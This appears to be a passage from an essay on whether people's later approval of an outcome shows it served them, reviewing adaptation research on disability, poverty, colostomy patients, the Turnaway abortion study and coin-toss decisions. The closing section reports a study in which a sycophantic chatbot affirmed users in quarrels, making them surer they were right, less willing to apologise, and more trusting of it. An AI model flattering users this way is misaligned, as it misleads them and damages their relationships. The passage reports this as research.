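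People can come to like an outcome before it happens. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 people shortly before the American presidential election of 2000, giving them different information about each candidate's chances. Democrats and Republicans thought a candidate's victory more desirable when it seemed more likely, even when he belonged to the other party. People who supported neither party did not shift in this way. In a second study, of 203 students considering a change in tuition fees, participants also adjusted their preferences only when they cared about the result.

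These people could not have learned from living with the outcome, because it had not happened yet. They might still have learned something from a forecast, since a likely winner has presumably impressed many voters. But this information should have swayed people without a party at least as much as those committed to one.

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied real events instead, surveying people in the days before and after San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles on city property, Ontario restricted smoking in certain public places, and Donald Trump took office in 2017. Each time, people viewed the change more favourably once it had taken effect, although they had known for some time that it was coming. There was no comparable city where the ban was called off at the last minute, so we can't rule out that something else changed that week. But people are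 unlikely to have learned much about Trump's merits as president in only a few days.

These findings suggest that some of Ana's adjustment could be over long before anyone interviews her. Even an interview on her first day back at her old desk may be too late to learn what she thought before she adapted.

Failure has a similar effect, but it may not change what people would enjoy. In *Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?*, Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020) gave about 1,300 people in six experiments a practice round on a test and told a random subset that they had done badly. Those people predicted that a later top score would make them less happy than the other participants predicted it would make them. When they did get a top score, they were about as happy as everyone else. Their earlier indifference had protected them from disappointment. This supports Breakey's observation that people readily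 drop their scorn for something once they can have it.

### From posters to a year of someone's life

We can roughly estimate how effects of this size would change the evidence from Ana. Take the earlier invented approval rates of 90 per cent among people whom an outcome served and 20 per cent among the rest. Suppose that opinions in each group follow a bell curve, that people approve when their opinion is above some threshold, and that living with an outcome raises everyone's opinion by 0.40 standard deviations, the size that Enisman and colleagues found. The approval rates then rise to 95 and 33 per cent. Approval becomes 2.9 times as probable if the outcome served the person, down from 4.5, and the chance that staying served Ana falls from 82 to 74 per cent. Her approval would still be useful evidence. The shift would have to be about two standard deviations, five times as large, to lower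 that chance to 53 per cent, where asking her is almost pointless.

The borrowed figure is only a stand-in because it measures how far two items moved apart, not how many people went from disapproving to approving. It could easily be too low for Ana. Most of the experiments lasted minutes, and participants didn't build their lives around a new poster, whereas Ana has had a year to make friends, form habits and meet Tomas.

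It could also be too high. It is easy to like a poster a little more when owning it gives you no new reason to dislike it. A bad job gives Ana fresh reasons every week, and she may not be able to ignore them for a year. We also know little about whether the effect of a single choice lasts that long. One group of researchers measured people's ratings again after three years and reported that the change had persisted. But Izuma and Murayama point out that the comparison choices were made three years after the original ones, when people may have been either more consistent or less so, and that the researchers reported no significant difference between the two conditions at that stage.

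The experimenters also picked pairs that people liked almost equally, because a small influence can reorder those. The results are therefore most relevant to close decisions, and Ana's may have been one. We can learn much less from them about someone who got the plainly worse outcome, since nobody in the poster experiments ended up with their last choice out of fifteen.

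## Panel studies and surveys of people living with loss or deprivation

For decades, most psychologists who studied happiness thought that people get used to almost anything. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) describes the theory that genes largely fix each person's usual level of happiness, called the set point, and that people soon return to it after any change in their lives. If that were right, Ana would be about equally satisfied a year later in either city, and her satisfaction would be no evidence about the advice. If people usually recover only partly, her satisfaction would still be some evidence. So we need to know how fully people recover from losses, and whether they recover more fully from some than from others.

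### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence for the set point is a 1978 study by the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues. They asked 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 people with neither experience to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. The lottery winners averaged 4.0, the paralysed group 3.0 and the comparison group 3.8.

Brickman's group found that the accident victims were less happy than the comparison group, by more than chance would easily explain. The lottery winners were slightly happier than the comparison group, and with so few people the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. Writers often cite these results as proof that winning the lottery makes nobody happier and that paralysed people are as happy as everyone else, but Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, point out that Brickman's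 group reported neither.

Brickman's group also questioned each person only once. The accident victims' average was above the middle of the scale, which surprised many readers. But without scores from before and soon after the accidents, we can't tell how much happiness the victims had lost or regained.

In the original version of the theory, which Brickman and Donald Campbell called the hedonic treadmill, everyone drifts back to feeling neutral. Headey and Wearing later proposed that people's usual level of happiness is on average above neutral and depends partly on personality, so that outgoing people tend to be happier and anxious people less happy. If Ana has always been cheerful, that may be why she says she is glad she stayed. An interviewer could allow for this only with a record of how satisfied she was before the job offer.

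### Following people into disability

In a panel study, researchers interview the same people year after year, so they know how satisfied a person was before a loss. Oswald and Powdthavee used a British panel whose members rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. They followed 61 people who became too disabled to work and had answered for at least five years in a row. These people averaged about 4.8 in each of the two years before they reported a disability, 3.7 in the year they reported it, and 4.1 two years later, so they regained about 0.4 of the 1.1 points they had lost.

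An average from 61 people is imprecise, so Oswald and Powdthavee also fitted an equation to the whole panel:

satisfaction = α₁ × D + α₂ × P + α₃ × D × P + other influences

Here D is 1 if the person is disabled this year and 0 if not, and P is the share of the previous three years in which they were disabled. Someone newly disabled has a P of 0, so the equation changes their satisfaction by α₁ alone. After three full years P is 1, and the change is α₁ + α₂ + α₃. For people who could not manage at least one everyday task, such as climbing stairs or getting dressed, the estimates were

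newly disabled: −0.600

after three years: −0.600 − 0.055 + 0.249 = −0.406

About a third of the loss had disappeared. Among people who could still manage such tasks, the loss shrank by about half, from 0.41 points to 0.20.

The psychologist Richard Lucas analysed the same survey data and concluded that people hardly adapt to disability. In the larger of his two panels, he followed 679 people for an average of about seven years before they became disabled and seven years after. Across the two panels, satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little.

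Oswald and Powdthavee think the disagreement is mostly about statistical method. Their main estimates use "fixed effects", which compare each person only with the same person in other years. Lucas's method is closer to "random effects", which also draw on differences between people. If people who have been disabled for years were already less satisfied than average before their disability, comparing them with newly disabled people may make that earlier unhappiness look like a failure to recover. When Oswald and Powdthavee applied random effects to their own data, they no longer found a recovery, and severe disability reduced satisfaction slightly more after three years than at the start.

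This is a good reason to prefer fixed effects, but the estimate still depends on the sample. With the same method, the estimated recovery from severe disability is more than 60 per cent if the sample includes only people who stayed in the panel throughout. Oswald and Powdthavee also say they could not resolve all the differences between their results and Lucas's.

Both sets of results have other problems. The people who became disabled were already less satisfied two years beforehand than people who never became disabled, probably because some of them were slowly falling ill. A return to that level would still leave them less satisfied than healthy people. Some people may also have changed what they mean by a 4 out of 7, though Oswald and Powdthavee found a similar recovery on a questionnaire about psychological distress.

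Average rates of recovery also hide large differences between people. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) reports a panel study of 11,680 people, 307 of whom became disabled. Four years into a disability, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied with life than moderately disagreeable people. If the same is true of other setbacks, an agreeable client's approval gives an adviser weaker evidence that the outcome served the client than a disagreeable client's approval does.

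Asking people how much their well-being has improved is simpler than tracking them over time, but they may misremember. In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011) surveyed patients who had just left hospital with a new colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. The patients' ratings of their well-being rose by about four points over the next month. When they were then asked to recall how they had felt at the start, their answers implied a rise of about nine points, close to the ten they had predicted. Their expectations of recovery seem to have influenced how they remembered it.

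In a second group, people who had recently lost a limb also expected to feel better within three months, but on average their well-being didn't change. Peeters and colleagues suggest that these patients may have done much of their adapting before the first survey, about six weeks after surgery. If so, researchers who interview people once a year will often miss the fastest part of adaptation. The 3.7 in the British panel may come from people who had already begun to recover.

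### Losses that people do not get used to

In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues used twenty years of German interviews to trace how satisfaction changes around several events. They could not rule out that people's satisfaction returns completely to its earlier level after marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or a layoff. But they found little sign that unemployed men adapt. Many people who are laid off presumably find another job, while men who remain unemployed are still living with the loss at each interview.

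Failing to rule out complete recovery does not show that it happens. Lucas, reviewing the German and British panels, concluded that adaptation is not inevitable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, he found that the boost from marriage fades within a couple of years and that people mostly adapt to losing a spouse. If they only mostly adapt, some loss may last, and it could be too small to detect in a sample with few widows.

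Poverty is more like unemployment. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People were less satisfied when they were poor, and even less so when they were poorer. They showed little sign of getting used to poverty while it lasted, and no particular cause of becoming poor explained this lack of adaptation.

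These results contradict the simple model in which every steady condition eventually feels neutral, unless we add Frederick and Loewenstein's constant. Or perhaps poverty isn't steady in the way the model assumes. A poor family faces a new bill every month and a school trip it can't pay for, and may never have a quiet stretch in which to get used to its situation.

The German results do not refute Sen's picture of the contented poor, because they concern different people. A panel can measure adaptation only if it has answers from before the loss, so it is most informative about people who became poor after a period out of poverty. Sen is most worried about people who have been poor all their lives. If one of them lowered his hopes at ten and joined a panel at twenty, researchers would record a steady level of satisfaction and could not know what it would otherwise have been.

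*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined results from 188 publications, covering 65,911 people and eight events in family and working life. Most of the events affected people's judgments of their lives more strongly and consistently than their feelings. Asking Ana to judge her life may therefore tell us more about what happened to her than a diary of her moods would. The effects of an event also did not depend on how desirable people generally consider it, so we can't use an event's reputation to predict its effect on anyone's satisfaction.

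### New houses in Latin American slums

People get used to improvements as well, and a randomised experiment has tested this. The charity TECHO builds small prefabricated houses for families living in the worst conditions in Latin American slums, often in homes of cardboard and tin with dirt floors. The new houses have a single room of 18 square metres, a sound roof and a raised floor, but no kitchen, bathroom or running water. TECHO could not build a house for every family, so it chose families by lottery. In *The Half-Life of Happiness*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015) compared the winners and losers among 2,373 households in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay.

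TECHO worked in two phases, and interviewers returned to all the settlements in a country at the same time, when families in one phase had spent an average of 16 months in their new houses and those in the other had spent 24. After 16 months, the share of families satisfied with their quality of life was about 20 percentage points higher among winners of the draw than among losers. After 24 months the gap was about 8 points, a fall of some 60 per cent in eight months. The gap in satisfaction with floors, walls and roofs also shrank, by 41 to 55 per cent.

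The lots decided who got a house, but not which settlements came first, so Galiani and colleagues checked whether families in the two phases had been similar beforehand. They found no significant differences in satisfaction. In El Salvador, some answers about quality of life were missing, mostly from families who had lost the draw, and the researchers counted 84 of these families as satisfied. Without that assumption, the gain at 16 months is 26 points, and a similar share of it fades.

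In the published version of the study, Galiani and colleagues (2018) forecast that the whole gain would be gone after 28 months, but nobody observed the rest of it disappearing. That forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the decline. If the gain kept shrinking by 60 per cent every eight months, a quarter of the gain left at 16 months would remain at 28 months, and some would last for years.

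The experiment counts against Frederick and Loewenstein's suggestion that people might not adapt to changes in basic necessities, since a dry place to sleep is surely one. But the families' satisfaction after two years understates how much they gained from the houses. A raised floor keeps out floodwater whether or not its owner still notices it, and presumably few of the families would have agreed to move back under the cardboard.

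The same distinction applies to losses. Panel studies measure satisfaction with life, while later approval is a judgment about a particular outcome. A widow's life satisfaction can return to its old level without her coming to approve of her husband's death.

### Illness that people do not report

In Sen's most striking example of reports that don't fit the physical facts, widows near Calcutta in 1944 rarely described themselves as unwell. He suggests a reason in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987). A woman who thinks of herself mainly as a member of a family may answer a question about her own welfare by considering how the family is doing. Her answer would then be sincere, and might even be accurate, but it would describe her family's welfare rather than her own.

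Sen (2002), in *Health*, makes a similar comparison between whole Indian states. He distinguishes a patient's "internal" view of their health from an "external" view such as a doctor's. In Kerala, nearly all young people could read and life expectancy was about 74 years, the highest in India. Yet people in Kerala reported more illness than people in any other state. People in Bihar, where lives were much shorter, reported the least, so allocating doctors by these reports alone would favor Kerala over Bihar.

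*Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) compares surveys from different years and finds that reported illness has remained well above the national average in Kerala and well below it in Bihar.

It is less clear that the people of Bihar have adapted. Someone who has never seen a doctor may not know that her tiredness is anaemia, in which case she lacks information and has not changed her standards. Some of the difference in reported illness may also be real, since people who live longer have more time to develop chronic illnesses. Reports of health can mislead us when we compare places with different schools, clinics and age profiles, but adaptation is only one possible reason.

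If, as Sen argues, disadvantaged people learn not to notice illness, the least advantaged people within a country should also report less of it. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested this with national surveys from India in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* People with no education instead reported more illness and poorer health than the most educated did. Studies in many populations have also found that people who rate their own health as poor are more likely to die in the following years.

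This evidence suggests that the widows were an extreme case and that we shouldn't assume poor people's answers are generally this inaccurate, though it doesn't show that the widows were well. Before discounting what someone says about her health, we would want a specific reason to think that people in her position under-report illness, such as a blood test result inconsistent with her answer.

### Contentment that surprises outsiders

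In 2001 the psychologists Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener published interviews with 83 people in Calcutta, including slum residents, sex workers and people who slept on the street. On average, they rated their lives as a whole slightly below neutral but were satisfied with most of the specific parts of life they were asked about. They were less satisfied than better-off groups but more satisfied than a visitor might expect, which Biswas-Diener and Diener attributed partly to their close relationships.

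Perhaps these people had stopped minding conditions that still harmed them. Or perhaps the visitor was wrong, because he could see the open drain but didn't know that a woman's sisters lived on either side of her. Her contentment with her family would then be a fair response to something good in her life, which she would have no need to adapt to.

The experiment helps us choose between these explanations, at least for housing. After 16 months, families who had won a new house were between 54 and 97 per cent more satisfied with its floor, walls, roof and protection from rain than families who had not. If slum dwellers had learned to be content with anything, the two groups would not have answered so differently. In terms of Frederick and Loewenstein's prisoner, the families' neutral point may have shifted, but they were still sensitive to the difference between a bad house and a better one.

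There is a similar disagreement about disability. In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the "disability paradox", because most outsiders expect such lives to go badly. Barnes's objection applies here, since the finding is a paradox only if we assume the outsiders are right.

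Panel data let us compare a disabled person's view of her life with her own earlier view, without adopting an outsider's. In the British panel, people with severe disabilities had an average life satisfaction of 4.05 out of 7, compared with 5.28 for people without a disability. These averages are consistent with Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews, since most people in a group can be doing well even if the group's average is lower. Outsiders who imagine constant misery are wrong, but it would also be wrong to infer from the interviews that becoming disabled usually leaves people no worse off in their own judgment.

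Oswald and Powdthavee's equation adjusts for income, but it can't separate the effect of a disability from the effect of losing a working life. Everyone they counted as disabled was unable to work, and people don't seem to get used to unemployment. If an employer could have kept some of them on by installing a lift, part of the fall in their satisfaction is due to the missing lift and not their impairment.

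Some evidence also suggests that outsiders misjudge how patients feel from hour to hour. Oswald and Powdthavee cite a 2005 study by Jason Riis and colleagues of people on haemodialysis, in which a machine regularly cleans the patient's blood. Riis's group recorded patients' moods during daily life instead of asking them to judge their lives overall, and found little evidence that they were less happy than healthy people. If patients were only exaggerating their satisfaction when asked for an overall judgment, their moods should have been worse than those of healthy people. A hedonist would conclude that the patients were doing about as well as healthy people. Someone who thinks that well-being also includes what a person can do would also consider how many hours a week the treatment took.

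### How much evidence is left after partial recovery

We can see how these rates of recovery affect later approval by returning to the invented figures, in which 90 per cent of people approve of an outcome that served them and 20 per cent approve of one that did not. If opinions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the groups' averages are about 2.1 standard deviations apart. Suppose that people whom the outcome did not serve recover some share of that gap, while the others stay as they were. Assuming even odds at the start, the third column shows the chance that the outcome served someone who approves of it, and the fourth shows the chance that it served someone who disapproves.

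| Share of the gap recovered | Approval if not served | Served, given approval | Served, given disapproval | A loss or change with roughly this recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 82% | 11% | Poverty in Germany |
| 30% | 42% | 68% | 15% | Severe disability in Britain |
| 50% | 59% | 61% | 19% | Moderate disability in Britain |
| All | 90% | 50% | 50% | Possibly divorce or a layoff |

With a recovery of 30 per cent, approval still raises our confidence from 50 to 68 per cent. With a recovery of 50 per cent, the increase is more modest, to 61 per cent. Disapproval remains much stronger evidence than approval in both cases. People's answers become useless only when they recover completely, and most estimates for disability fall well short of that.

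The table uses the same recovery rate for approval as for satisfaction with life. This greatly understates the value of approval as evidence in the widow's case, because she is satisfied again and still wishes her husband had lived. It may overstate that value in Ana's case, because her attachment to Tomas could make her glad she stayed whether or not her satisfaction had recovered.

How much we can infer from Ana's gladness also depends on the kind of harm we are worried about. If staying had left her poor or out of work, she would probably still be unhappy about it a year later, so her gladness is fairly good evidence that it did not. If staying kept her from a more interesting career that she has since stopped thinking about, we have much less reason to expect a complaint. We could have found out about the first kind of harm from her bank statements, but for the second we have little to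 go on except what she tells us.

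## Comparisons of people who received opposite outcomes

We could learn more from Ana's gladness if we asked the same question of a comparison arm, a group of similar people who took the job. If most of them wished they had stayed, her gladness would be stronger evidence that staying served her.

Researchers can seldom assign people to outcomes that matter much, such as illness, parenthood or divorce. But anatomy, clinic rules and a coin toss have occasionally divided similar people into groups that can be compared.

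### Permanent and reversible colostomies

Some people with a colostomy will need the bag for life. For others, surgeons can later reverse the operation and restore normal bowel function. The kind a patient gets depends mostly on anatomy, so there is no obvious reason for one group to be better at coping than the other.

Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Happily Hopeless* (2009), followed 71 patients of a Michigan hospital, 30 with a permanent colostomy or similar opening and 41 with a reversible one. In surveys one week, one month and six months after going home, the patients rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 and placed their life on a ladder from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best.

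| | Satisfaction, one week | Satisfaction, six months | Ladder, one week | Ladder, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent colostomy | 4.06 | 4.52 | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Reversible colostomy | 4.44 | 3.95 | 5.80 | 5.29 |

Almost anybody would rather have a temporary disability than a permanent one. Yet after six months the patients whose disability was permanent were more satisfied, so ranking the two outcomes by these scores would put the worse one first. Smith and colleagues suggest that hope makes it harder to adapt. A patient who might soon be rid of her ostomy bag may not make the effort to accept it, and thinking about life without it may remind her of what is wrong with life now. Gilbert and Ebert found a similar pattern with much less at stake, when students grew fonder of a photograph they couldn't exchange.

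The study was small. Only 45 patients returned the last survey, and Smith and colleagues left out the scores of those who had already had their reversal. That left 33 people with scores at both the start and the end, 19 with permanent colostomies and 14 with reversible ones. The two groups' trends differed by more than chance would easily explain, and the difference also appeared among these 33. But the fall in the reversible group's scores, taken alone, could be due to chance.

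Leaving out patients who had a reversal may also have affected the result. Thirteen people reported a reversal before the six-month survey, so by then the reversible group consisted of people still waiting for one. Some of them may have been unhappy about a delay or a complication.

The patients weren't assigned to the two groups at random, either. Cancer was among the reasons given by 18 of the 30 patients in the permanent group but only 7 of the 41 in the other, and having a tumour removed is a good reason to feel better six months later. Smith and colleagues adjusted for the cause of the operation, the patient's sex and the symptoms, which were about equally troublesome in both groups. With so few patients, this adjustment can't rule out every other difference.

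The satisfaction questionnaire normally includes the statement "If I could live my life over, I would change nothing". Smith and colleagues dropped it because it might have a special meaning for someone who had just become disabled. It was also the item that came closest to measuring later approval. A patient with a permanent colostomy might have become quite satisfied with her life and still disagreed with that statement.

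### Current and former patients

Some people have lived both with a colostomy and without one. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public. It used the time trade-off method, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to be free of a condition. Someone who thinks ten years with a colostomy are worth as much as eight years without one gives life with a colostomy a value of 0.8.

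Jeong and Cairns (2016), in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, list the average values:

| Who was judging | Value of life with a colostomy | Years they would give up out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| Former patients | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| Members of the public | 0.63 | 3.7 |

By Elster's reversibility test, this looks like adaptation, since patients seem to lose their good opinion of life with a colostomy once they no longer have one. Smith and colleagues think former patients may instead have forgotten what it was like and relied on a theory of how bad it must have been. That would explain why their answers match those of people who never had a colostomy.

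Another possibility is that the former patients remember their condition accurately. Their colostomies had all been reversible, so if hope does interfere with adapting, they may never have got used to them, while many of the current patients had no prospect of a reversal and did get used to theirs.

*Whose utilities for decision analysis?* (1990) compared rectal cancer patients whose surgery had left them with a colostomy with patients who had received radiotherapy and had no colostomy. Jeong and Cairns report that the surgical patients valued life with a colostomy at 0.915, while the radiotherapy patients valued it at 0.804. This comparison doesn't rely on memory, but the radiotherapy patients had to guess what living with a colostomy would be like.

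Although these groups disagree, none treats a colostomy as equal to normal bowel function. Even current patients would give up about a year and a half of life in ten to be rid of it. They were comparing one outcome with the other, so they could be content with their lives and still say which they would prefer. By contrast, patients in the study of permanent and reversible colostomies rated only the life they had.

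### Women who received or were denied an abortion

The Turnaway Study, led by the demographer Diana Greene Foster, compares much larger groups over a longer time. It recruited women between 2008 and 2010 at 30 American clinics, each with a limit on how late in pregnancy it would perform an abortion. Some women arrived up to two weeks before the limit and had the abortion. Others arrived up to three weeks after it, and the clinic turned them away. The study also included women who had abortions in the first three months of pregnancy. Interviewers telephoned all of them about eight days later and then every six months for five years.

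Rocca, Samari and colleagues (2020), in *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion*, analysed the answers of 667 women who had abortions. At every interview, about 95 per cent of those who answered said that, given the situation, the decision had been right for them. Commentators often quote a figure of 99 per cent at five years, which is a prediction from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the women and for dropout.

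A 2021 paper by Rocca's group covers 161 women who were denied an abortion and gave birth. Its figures appear in an article by Snyder (2024), who runs an anti-abortion organisation. A week after the clinic turned them away, 65 per cent of the women still wished they could have had the abortion or didn't know whether they did. That share fell to 12 per cent by the first interview after the birth, 7 per cent around the child's first birthday and 4 per cent after five years.

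About 95 per cent of the women who had abortions approved of having had one, and 96 per cent of those who were denied one no longer wished for it. The women who had abortions already approved a week later, so there was hardly any increase for adaptation to explain, though they may have come to accept the decision before the first interview. Most of the women who were denied an abortion changed their minds, mainly before the first interview after the birth, when they had had little time to find out how a child would affect their income or work. Rocca's group found that these women's feelings about the denial improved as they bonded with the baby, as we would expect if Harman is right about attachment.

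People's feelings about a decision can also differ from their approval of it. Among the women who had abortions, relief fell from about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4 a week afterwards to 1.0 after five years, and sadness, guilt and regret faded too, but approval of the decision did not change. Rocca, Kimport and colleagues (2015), in *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States*, note that a quarter of women had mainly negative feelings in the first week, although 95 per cent thought they had decided correctly.

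Women's approval of having had an abortion depended partly on how much stigma they perceived in their community. At five years, the model predicted that 0.5 per cent of women who perceived none would withhold approval, compared with 2.3 per cent of those who perceived a lot. Stigma may have made having had an abortion worse for these women, or it may only have made them less willing to call it right.

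### Different questions and similar answers

The two figures of about 95 per cent come from different questions. The women who had abortions judged a decision they had made, and the question included the words "given the situation", so they were meant to take their circumstances as fixed. The other women had no abortion to judge, so the interviewers asked whether they still wished for one. By then, granting that wish would have meant that their child did not exist. Like Harman's young mother, a woman might say that she no longer wishes for the abortion but that having a child then was bad for her. She might even think that the clinic should have helped her.

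A summary by the Guttmacher Institute reports how women felt about having received or been denied an abortion a week earlier. Relief was much more common among women who had an abortion near the gestational limit (90 per cent) than among those turned away (49 per cent). Regret differed less, at 41 per cent and 50 per cent respectively.

*Does abortion reduce self-esteem and life satisfaction?* (Biggs, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2014) compared women's answers to identical questions. A week after seeking an abortion, women who were turned away and later gave birth reported lower self-esteem than women who had abortions near the limit. Their life satisfaction was also slightly lower, but chance could explain the difference. Within about a year, the two groups' answers to both questions had converged. Different wording therefore doesn't fully explain the similar approval figures, since the groups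 also converged when asked the same questions.

Their circumstances took longer to converge. Snyder describes findings by Foster and her colleagues that, six months on, the women denied an abortion were more likely to be unemployed, to receive public assistance and to live below the poverty line. Many of these gaps narrowed, and by the end of the study the groups had similar incomes and employment rates. Discover's *Denying Abortions Can Negatively Impact a Woman's Future Well-Being* reports that women who carried the pregnancy to term also had more physical problems during the five years. Around the child's first birthday, 93 per cent of these women no longer wished for the abortion, a figure that gives no hint of their hardship. Bank records and medical notes would show that hardship, but not what the women's children meant to them.

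Only 37.5 per cent of eligible women agreed to take part, and about seven in ten of those who began were still answering in the last two years. The women who refused may have felt differently. Similar shares agreed in each group, which makes the comparison between groups more reliable than the percentages for each group, though the kinds of women who refused may still have differed. The groups also differed somewhat from the start. Of the women who were denied an abortion and gave birth, 40 per cent had a job, compared with 54 per cent of those who had an abortion near the limit. The women who gave birth were also younger on average and more often childless.

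Snyder objects that the researchers apply a double standard by calling it "decision rightness" when women approve of their abortions but coping when women are glad they gave birth. She is right that the survey answers alone don't justify describing the two groups differently, because anyone who discounts one group's approval as adaptation has to consider discounting the other's. But the women who had abortions got what they had asked for, while those who gave birth had asked for abortions too. Their histories help us explain each group's approval, but don't show which outcome served the women better.

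### Why equal approval cannot rank two outcomes

If the two groups were perfectly matched and their answers meant the same thing, then of every hundred women, 95 would approve after having the abortion and 96 would approve after being denied it. Five would not approve in the first case and four would not in the second, so at least 91 would approve either way.

If approving meant "this was better for me than the alternative", each of those 91 women would be wrong after at least one of the two outcomes, because each outcome can't be better than the other. We can't tell which from her answer. At most four women in a hundred would approve only of the abortion, and at most five only of having been denied it. Only these women could meet Howard's condition of being glad of one outcome and regretting the other. The difference between the two figures, one in a hundred, is much too small to detect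 in a group of 161.

Equal approval doesn't show that the two outcomes were equally good. We would also see it if one was much better and people came to approve of both. We can illustrate this with the invented approval rates used earlier. Suppose moving would be better for 80 per cent of a large group of people in Ana's position, and staying would be better for the other 20 per cent. Coin tosses decide who moves. Without adaptation, 90 per cent of the people who got the outcome that was better for them approve of it, as do 20 per cent of the rest.

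| Share of disappointed people who come round | Approval among those who moved | Approval among those who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 34% |
| Half, in both cities | 88% | 67% |
| Nine in ten, in both cities | 98% | 93% |
| Half of those who moved, nine in ten of those who stayed | 88% | 93% |

In every row, moving is better for four people in five, but the gap in approval shrinks from 42 percentage points to about 4 as more people come to approve of the outcome they got. With a gap that small, we would need nearly 400 people in each city to have a good chance of detecting it. For any one person, the likelihood ratio of approval would be close to 1.

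In the last row, people adapt more readily in one city than in the other, and approval is higher for the outcome that serves fewer people. The colostomy patients may be a real example, since those with the worse prospects seem to have adapted more. Comparing approval between groups therefore helps us rank outcomes only if we also have some idea of how much each group adapted.

For someone who thinks that well-being is simply satisfaction with one's life, the convergence that Biggs and colleagues found is evidence that the two groups were doing about equally well after a year or so. Sen would reply that the women might still have differed in health, money and freedom. But even on the satisfaction view, we should base the conclusion on the women's satisfaction scores, not on their approval of the outcome.

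### Decisions made by tossing a coin

In 2013 the economist Steven Levitt set up a website for people who couldn't make up their minds. Visitors chose a question, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, and the site tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant making no change for at least two months. Levitt collected about 22,500 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, and surveyed people two and six months later.

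Levitt (2021) found in *Heads or Tails* that, on important questions, people whose coin toss favored making a change were happier six months later than those whose toss favored carrying on as before. Across all the decisions, people whose toss favored change were also substantially more likely to say that they had decided correctly and would decide the same way again.

Many people ignored the coin. An earlier version of the paper, Levitt (2016), reports that on important questions heads made people only 11 percentage points more likely to change. Comparing everyone who changed with everyone who didn't would be misleading, because people who quit their jobs differ from people who stay in many other ways. Levitt therefore used the toss itself to estimate the effect of changing:

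effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

The estimate applies to people who would follow the coin, and it assumes that the toss affected their happiness only through what they did. At six months, the estimate was about one standard deviation, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. The coin swayed only 11 people in a hundred, so this estimate implies that the whole heads group was about 0.2 points happier than the whole tails group. The formula multiplies that gap, and any error in it, by nine. If seeing heads cheered people up by 0.05 points whatever they then did, the estimate would be almost half a point too high.

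Levitt checked for such errors using ratings from friends and relatives whom some participants had named. These ratings suggested that happy people were more likely to answer the surveys, but no more so after heads than after tails. They also confirmed that people who made a change were happier than those who didn't, but there were too few ratings to check the estimate based on the toss. The participants were mostly young, well-educated men who followed Levitt's work and were willing to let a coin settle a serious question, so the size of the effect may be quite different for other people.

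The random toss makes the gap easier to interpret, because people who got heads and people who got tails should have been alike beforehand. If everyone had adapted fully to whatever they did, the two groups would have been equally happy and equally approving, so at least some of the people who carried on as before must not have adapted fully. They had only six months to do so, and unlike the women who gave birth in the Turnaway Study, people who stay in a job don't usually gain someone new to love.

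People who stayed could also still leave. Someone who quits has usually lost the old job for good, while someone who stays can keep wondering whether to resign, like a patient waiting for a reversal. Part of the gap could therefore exist because the people who left adapted more, having made a decision they couldn't undo. The timing counts somewhat against this. Gilbert and Ebert's students came to like a final choice more within days, but two months after the coin toss, Levitt's estimate for important decisions was still too small to distinguish from chance. A real improvement, such as finding a better job, could easily take longer than two months.

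If the result does reflect benefit, people who can't decide whether to leave a job tend to be too cautious, and Ana might have been even gladder if she had left. The other half of her decision was whether to move. "Should I move?" was one of the questions on the site, but on the two-month survey people who got heads had moved no more often than people who got tails, so we can't use the toss to estimate how moving affected them.

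## Evidence from users of AI systems and from training on hindsight

Nobody in those comparisons had acted on an AI system's advice. Developers have many judgments from people who have acted on such advice, but these people usually rate an answer within minutes, before they can know how the advice will turn out. A few researchers have collected judgments made after people acted, or weeks later, and these often differ from the immediate ones.

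### Ratings given on the spot

A person can change during a single conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot. One version affirmed what the person had done, about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other did not. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the affirming version were about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality.

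We don't know who was at fault in those quarrels. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where a crowd of online readers had blamed the person they were playing. Flattery still made them more sure that they were right. In one of these experiments, it made no detectable difference whether they believed a human or an AI had written the reply.

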